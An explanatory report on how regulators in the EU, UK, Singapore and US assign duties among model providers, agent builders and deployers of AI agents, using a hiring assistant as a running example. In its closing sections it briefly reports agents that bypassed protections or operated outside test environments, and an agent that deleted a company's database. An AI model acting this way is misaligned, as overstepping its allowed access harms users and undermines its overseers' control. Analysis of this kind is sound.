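Unlike a court, which normally acts after someone has suffered a loss, a regulator can require companies to test an agent, keep records or warn people beforehand. It can also punish a company that doesn't, even if nobody has been hurt. Fines usually go to the state, so anyone the agent harms must still claim compensation separately.

Before anyone knows how an agent will fail, rules like these have to name the company that must act. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this in the most detail.

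### A hiring assistant under the EU AI Act

Suppose a retailer in Spain buys a hiring assistant from a software firm. The assistant reads applications, ranks the applicants, answers their questions and books interviews. The firm built the assistant on a model it rents from a large AI company. The AI company is the model provider, the software firm is the agent builder and the retailer is the deployer.

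The Act calls the first two companies "providers", one of a general-purpose AI model and the other of an AI system. Reed and colleagues find this vocabulary unhelpful because it doesn't single out the company in the middle. They call that company the "deployer", though the Act uses that word for the retailer.

Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so all three companies have duties:

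| Company | Main duties | Start date | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model for companies that build on it; publish a summary of its training data | August 2025 for new models | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Agent builder | Manage risks, test the assistant, build in logging and human oversight, and certify and register it before sale | December 2027 | National authorities |
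| Employer | Follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the assistant, inform staff and applicants, and keep logs for at least six months | December 2027 | National authorities |

Article 53 of the Act requires the model provider to give the software firm enough documentation to understand the model's abilities and limits and how to integrate it. At a minimum, the documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the formats it accepts and the origin of its training data. It doesn't have to include safety test results. The provider must keep fuller technical records for the AI Office, and may withhold trade secrets from its customers. The software firm might therefore learn that the model can make mistakes with long documents, but not how often the model ranks applicants with career breaks too low.

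Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties are aimed more at dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks than at harms such as unfair hiring.

The software firm has most of the duties for preventing unfair hiring. It has to look for foreseeable risks, use suitable data, measure accuracy and design the assistant so that a person can override its rankings. For hiring systems, the firm checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. The retailer has to use the assistant as instructed, watch for problems and report serious ones. An applicant can ask the retailer to explain the assistant's part in a decision that significantly affects them.

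The maximum fine for breaking most of these duties depends on the company's size. If the software firm is a small business with a turnover of €20 million, it could owe up to €600,000, or 3% of that turnover. A model provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for breaking its own duties.

The AI Office supervises the AI company that provides the model, while a Spanish authority supervises the other two companies. If the Spanish authority found unfair rankings, it might need the AI Office's help to find out whether the model caused them. If the AI company had built the hiring assistant itself, it would have had both sets of duties, and the AI Office could have supervised the model and the assistant together.

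### The duties in force in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, changed the timetable. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. They were postponed partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready.

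For now, the Act requires much more of the model provider than of the software firm or the retailer. The model provider has had to document new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026. The provider has until August 2027 to document models already on the market in August 2025.

A few of the Act's other rules already affect the hiring assistant. Companies may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the software firm couldn't sell a feature that scored how nervous applicants seemed in video interviews. Since August 2026, the firm has also had to design the assistant so that applicants know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

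Older laws give applicants some protection before December 2027. Discrimination law applies to the retailer no matter who made its software, and EU data protection law restricts important decisions made by software alone. But the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to test the assistant for unfair rankings.

Even then, many assistants that companies put on the market before the deadline will be exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly. A builder might avoid improving an old product so that it stays exempt. It is also unclear how often a new model would count as a significant change, although a switch like HubSpot's from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 can alter an agent's behaviour even when its instructions stay the same.

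### When a customer becomes a provider

A company can take on the software firm's duties without writing any software. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The third route could surprise employers. Suppose the retailer tells a general office agent to rank its job applicants instead of buying a hiring assistant. If the agent's maker didn't intend it for hiring, the retailer has changed its purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system. The retailer would then have to document and assess an agent that it can't inspect. The maker would have to help by providing information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system. A sentence in the maker's terms could be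 enough to rule that out, which would leave the retailer with the legal duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

A recruitment agency that sells the software firm's assistant under its own name becomes the provider, although the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.

Companies that retrain a model face a separate test. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission says that a company generally becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A common estimate for training is:

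Calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

If the software firm retrains a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of old job applications, it uses about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ calculations. The threshold is nearly 17,000 times higher, so the firm doesn't become the model's provider.

The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the work that went into a change rather than its effects. A small amount of retraining can weaken a model's safeguards or teach it the prejudices in a company's past hiring decisions. The software firm would still be responsible for the finished hiring assistant because the Act treats hiring as high-risk. For an agent with a lower-risk purpose, such as changing hotel bookings, the same retraining might create few duties for anyone under the Act.

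Article 25 also requires the builder of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, tools and services. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the builder needs to comply. This could strengthen the software firm's position in negotiations with the model provider, whose standard terms promise little about performance. But the Act doesn't require a supplier to hand over any particular test result, and a small builder still has little bargaining power.

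The agreement is harder to arrange for an open-weight model because a company that downloads one may have no contact with its developer, as with Airbnb and Qwen. The Act still requires the agreement, since its exemption for suppliers of free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The Act also excuses developers of many open-source models from preparing documentation for builders, unless the models are among the most powerful.

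### Britain's reliance on existing law

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) presents a joint statement of 30 October on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. According to Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), its main message is that the law still applies to AI agents and especially to the companies that offer them to consumers.

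The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business that uses an AI agent to serve customers is responsible for what the agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. The business should check that the agent is trained to respect customers' rights, have a person review its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. If a British hotel's agent kept refusing refunds that guests were entitled to, the hotel couldn't defend itself by blaming the company that built the agent.

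A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. A hotel group with a turnover of £10 million could be fined up to £1 million. If its contract caps the agent builder's liability at a year's fees, the group would recover very little of this from the builder.

The builder is in a different position if it sells an agent directly to consumers. On 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) set out what it expects of such suppliers. They must explain an agent's risks and limits, both when people sign up and while they use it, and make it easy for them to control what the agent can access and what it can do on its own. The contract must not contain surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. A supplier that advertised an agent as able to manage someone's shopping, but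 used the small print to make the customer responsible for all its mistakes, would probably struggle to meet this standard.

Whether British consumer law directly covers an agent builder depends largely on who its customers are. Meta has to treat Muse's users fairly because they are its customers. A company that builds an agent for a hotel has the hotel as its customer, so the guest's protection comes mainly through the hotel.

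Job applicants generally aren't consumers of the company they apply to, so they rely more on equality and data protection law than on consumer law. Data protection law can apply to the software firm that supplies a hiring assistant, because the firm often processes applicants' details for the employer. In 2024, the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools before any particular applicant had proved a loss. It made almost 300 recommendations, including collecting less personal information and checking for bias.

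In finance, the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime also makes named people inside firms responsible for particular parts of the business. This resembles Thompson's proposal to appoint people in advance to watch over an organisation. The regime works within a bank, but a bank's senior manager has no authority over the company that trains the model the bank uses. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, although the FCA has much more direct power over the firms it authorises.

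Loosemore points out that the four regulators mainly protect consumers, and that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. In these cases the state would be the tool provider, and a wrong benefit claim could do more lasting harm than a wrong hotel booking.

### Singapore and the United States

Other governments have chosen different companies to regulate:

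| Rule | Who must act and how | Enforcement | Is the agent builder covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that use agents should limit their powers, assign human responsibility, and test and monitor them | None of its own, since it is voluntary | Yes, as guidance |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Only if it also develops such a model |
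| New York's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027 | Developers of the largest models must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Only if it also develops such a model |
| AI AGENT Act, a US bill | Consumer-facing agents would need limited, revocable permission from users and records of their actions | None unless it becomes law | Yes, for consumer agents |
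| US guidance on banks' model risk, April 2026 | Banks should test and monitor their models, but generative and agentic AI are out of scope | Federal bank supervisors | No |

Singapore's framework, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, comes closest to covering the whole supply chain. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data before using it, require human approval at important points, and divide responsibilities with model developers, agent builders and tool providers. The retailer could use it as a checklist when buying the hiring assistant. But the retailer could not use it to force the software firm to cooperate, and other laws would determine who had to pay for any harm.

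California's and New York's laws focus on the start of the chain. Both mainly address disasters that the most powerful models might cause, such as through large cyberattacks or help in making weapons. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A hiring assistant built on one of these models might benefit indirectly from better safety work, but neither law requires anyone to test whether the assistant treats applicants fairly.

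Senator Mark Warner's bill targets agents much more directly. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, it would require permissions to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would also have to identify standards for how agents prove their identity to online platforms. Such standards could have helped Railway recognise that an agent had sent the command to delete PocketOS's database. But the bill covers consumer-facing agents, so it would probably not apply to PocketOS's coding agent or a hiring assistant sold to employers.

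The April guidance from federal bank supervisors excludes generative and agentic AI because, the supervisors said, these systems are new and changing quickly. Supervisors expect banks to test an ordinary statistical model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, but the guidance doesn't cover an AI agent that can cancel the loan. Banks that use agents still have general duties to operate safely and manage their suppliers, but they have less specific advice on how to test an agent than on how to test a much simpler model.

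### Tools chosen while the agent runs

The AI Act assumes that a builder can describe a system and its intended purpose before selling it. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent's user sets the goal, while the agent chooses how to reach it, perhaps by calling on other agents. Its behaviour can also drift as it builds up experience, so an assessment made before the sale may not cover what the agent later does.

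Suppose the hiring assistant can't confirm an applicant's diploma, finds another company's background-checking agent online and passes it the applicant's details. That agent confuses the applicant with someone of the same name, and the assistant rejects the applicant. The software firm had no written agreement with the background-checking company and never tested the two agents together. The retailer followed the instructions it was given, and the model provider didn't know that either agent existed.

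The applicant still has someone to hold responsible. The software firm could have limited the assistant to approved services, and letting it recruit unknown ones makes it hard for the firm to meet its risk management duties. The retailer made the hiring decision and remains subject to discrimination and data protection law. The Act works fairly well for a restricted agent, but a builder may be unable to comply if its agent can use any tool it finds.

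The gap is wider for general-purpose agents, because Article 25 works best when someone makes a deliberate change at a definite time. A builder may sell an agent for office work, a customer may connect it to personnel files, and the agent may start ranking staff as a step towards a broader goal. The builder never sold the agent for that use, and the customer never explicitly decided to change its purpose.

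Regulators reply that general duties still apply. Under the CMA's approach, the business that uses an agent is responsible for what it does, so a customer doesn't need to know which tool the agent chose. This gives the customer someone to complain to and encourages the business to buy a safer agent. It does less to prevent mistakes. A hotel, for example, can check whether refunds follow its policy, but it can't find out why the model misunderstood the policy or require the model provider to fix it.

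The comparison with employees also has limits. Reed and colleagues argue that agents are less predictable than employees because they don't reason as people do and can't reliably explain their decisions. A manager can ask an employee why they rejected an applicant, though employees don't always give their real reasons either. The comparison is more useful for deciding who must answer to the public than for deciding how to supervise software.

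British regulators accept that existing law doesn't settle everything. According to Reed and colleagues, a review for the FCA recognised that handing decisions to agents could make it hard for the regulator to identify who was responsible in practice. The ICO has asked for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that the ICO also told the government that current ways of training foundation models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law.

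Consumer law has a further weakness when an agent does the buying. It often protects people by requiring sellers to tell them about prices, risks and cancellation rights. The law professor Christoph Busch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that these disclosures assume a person will read and weigh them. If an agent buys a holiday without showing its user the cancellation terms, the user may not know them even if the seller disclosed them in full.

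### Moving duties up the chain

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents. At the lowest levels, users would bear most of the liability because they supervise the agent closely. At the highest, more of it would move to developers because users would have little control. The model is Britain's law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the driving seat from some penalties while the car drives itself. Insurers pay victims quickly and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

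The principle is sensible, but agents are harder to classify than cars. A customer can often turn human approval on or off, so the same hiring assistant might have a low level of autonomy in one company and a high level in another. If turning off approval moved liability to the developer, customers could reduce their own responsibility by supervising less. A rule would have to distinguish control the customer gave up from control it never had. Cars also do one kind of task, so a regulator can test and certify them before they go on the road.

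Interface uses "developer" for several companies, so its scheme doesn't fully settle how the model provider and the software firm should share the burden. Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the business that uses the agent primarily responsible, while giving each supplier duties that match what it contributes, knows, controls and could prevent. The model provider might then have to test for biased rankings in general, and the software firm might have to test for them with its own instructions and tools. This approach fits the supply chain better, but it requires the regulator to know a lot about how each product works.

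The regulator also has to set the requirements high enough. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the upstream developer cuts back on safety. Hiring rules that applied only to the software firm could have a similar effect if customers' demand for safety had been keeping the model provider careful.

The legal scholar Christina Lee, also cited by The Regulatory Review, calls developers "shadow principals" because their design choices can continue to shape whom an agent serves without the user seeing it. For example, a shopping agent might favour shops that share revenue with its developer. The CMA's guidance already requires a comparison service to disclose links with suppliers, so existing law covers part of this problem. Lee would go further and adapt the duty of loyalty that human agents owe the people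 they represent.

### Investigations and changes so far

Most known regulatory action on agents has consisted of enquiries and negotiation. On 8 October 2026, the ICO disclosed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that had bypassed protections or reached outside systems during testing. The ICO's director of technology regulation said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Ten of the largest model developers had made or promised changes to how they protect personal data. Neely notes that the ICO had imposed no penalties and found nobody in breach.

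After several weeks of talks, the CMA got Meta to make its terms fairer to consumers before Muse's launch. The CMA is still reviewing how the product works. Other companies may have been less cooperative. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the four regulators wrote that firms had not consistently engaged with them early or openly, according to Loosemore.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, consumers' data and agents that operated outside their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks companies will now need detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied, though the FTC has not formally required them. The agency can also act if developers break safety commitments they made at the White House around the end of September.

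The FTC has been more hesitant about blaming a company for what its customers might do. In 2024, it imposed an order on Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the agency was punishing a developer because others could misuse a general tool. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC had cancelled the order. An agent builder could make a similar argument if its customer misused an agent, but the argument would be less convincing if the agent did something harmful that the customer had not asked for.

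In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California goes further than these inquiries by asking a court for penalties and changes to the company's practices. Like the ICO and FTC inquiries, the lawsuit concerns companies that build or test powerful AI systems themselves. None of the three directly tests what a software firm owes the public when it builds an agent on another company's model.
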